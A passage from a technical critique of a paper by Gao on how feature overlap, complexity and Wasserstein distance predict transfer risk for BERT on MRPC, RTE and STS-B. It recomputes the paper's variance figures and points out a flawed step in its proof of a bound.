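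| Variance explained, as printed | | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Variance explained, recomputed | | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Gao reports that overlap and complexity together explain 83% of the variance in risk, while W2 explains only 9%. The paper's own table contradicts the second figure. In a linear fit to its six pairs, W2 explains 92% of the variance, and ordering the pairs by W2 also orders them by risk, except for one swap between neighbours. Kullback–Leibler divergence does predict risk poorly, since it is lowest for a pair with the second-highest risk.

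The complexity values are also hard to reconcile with their definition. Gao sets the number of clusters to the number of labels, which is two for MRPC and RTE. The entropy of two clusters is at most 1 bit (0.69 nats), but three of the four values for these tasks exceed 1. Risk is the error rate for MRPC and RTE but one minus a correlation for STS-B, so the risks are not fully comparable across tasks. The two STS-B pairs have the highest risk, complexity and W2 and the lowest overlap, so they contribute much of every correlation.

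With a larger version of BERT, the risk fell for all six pairs, by 0.032 on average. Gao takes this as evidence that larger models are less affected by poor overlap and high complexity. But larger models usually do better on these tasks anyway, and six pairs at two sizes are not enough to separate the two explanations.

Gao also presents a bound in which the risk rises with 1 minus the overlap and with the complexity, but the proof does not establish it. One step replaces √(1 − overlap) with the smaller number 1 − overlap, so the result is no longer an upper bound. For an overlap of 0.78, this step replaces 0.47 with 0.22. Gao describes the complexity term as a heuristic addition.

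High overlap cannot guarantee transfer without some limit on distance, because overlap depends only on the directions of the features. With a single feature, the upstream values already span the whole line, so the overlap is 1 however far the downstream values move. The earlier counterexample with min(x, 1) therefore has an overlap of 1, even though transfer fails.
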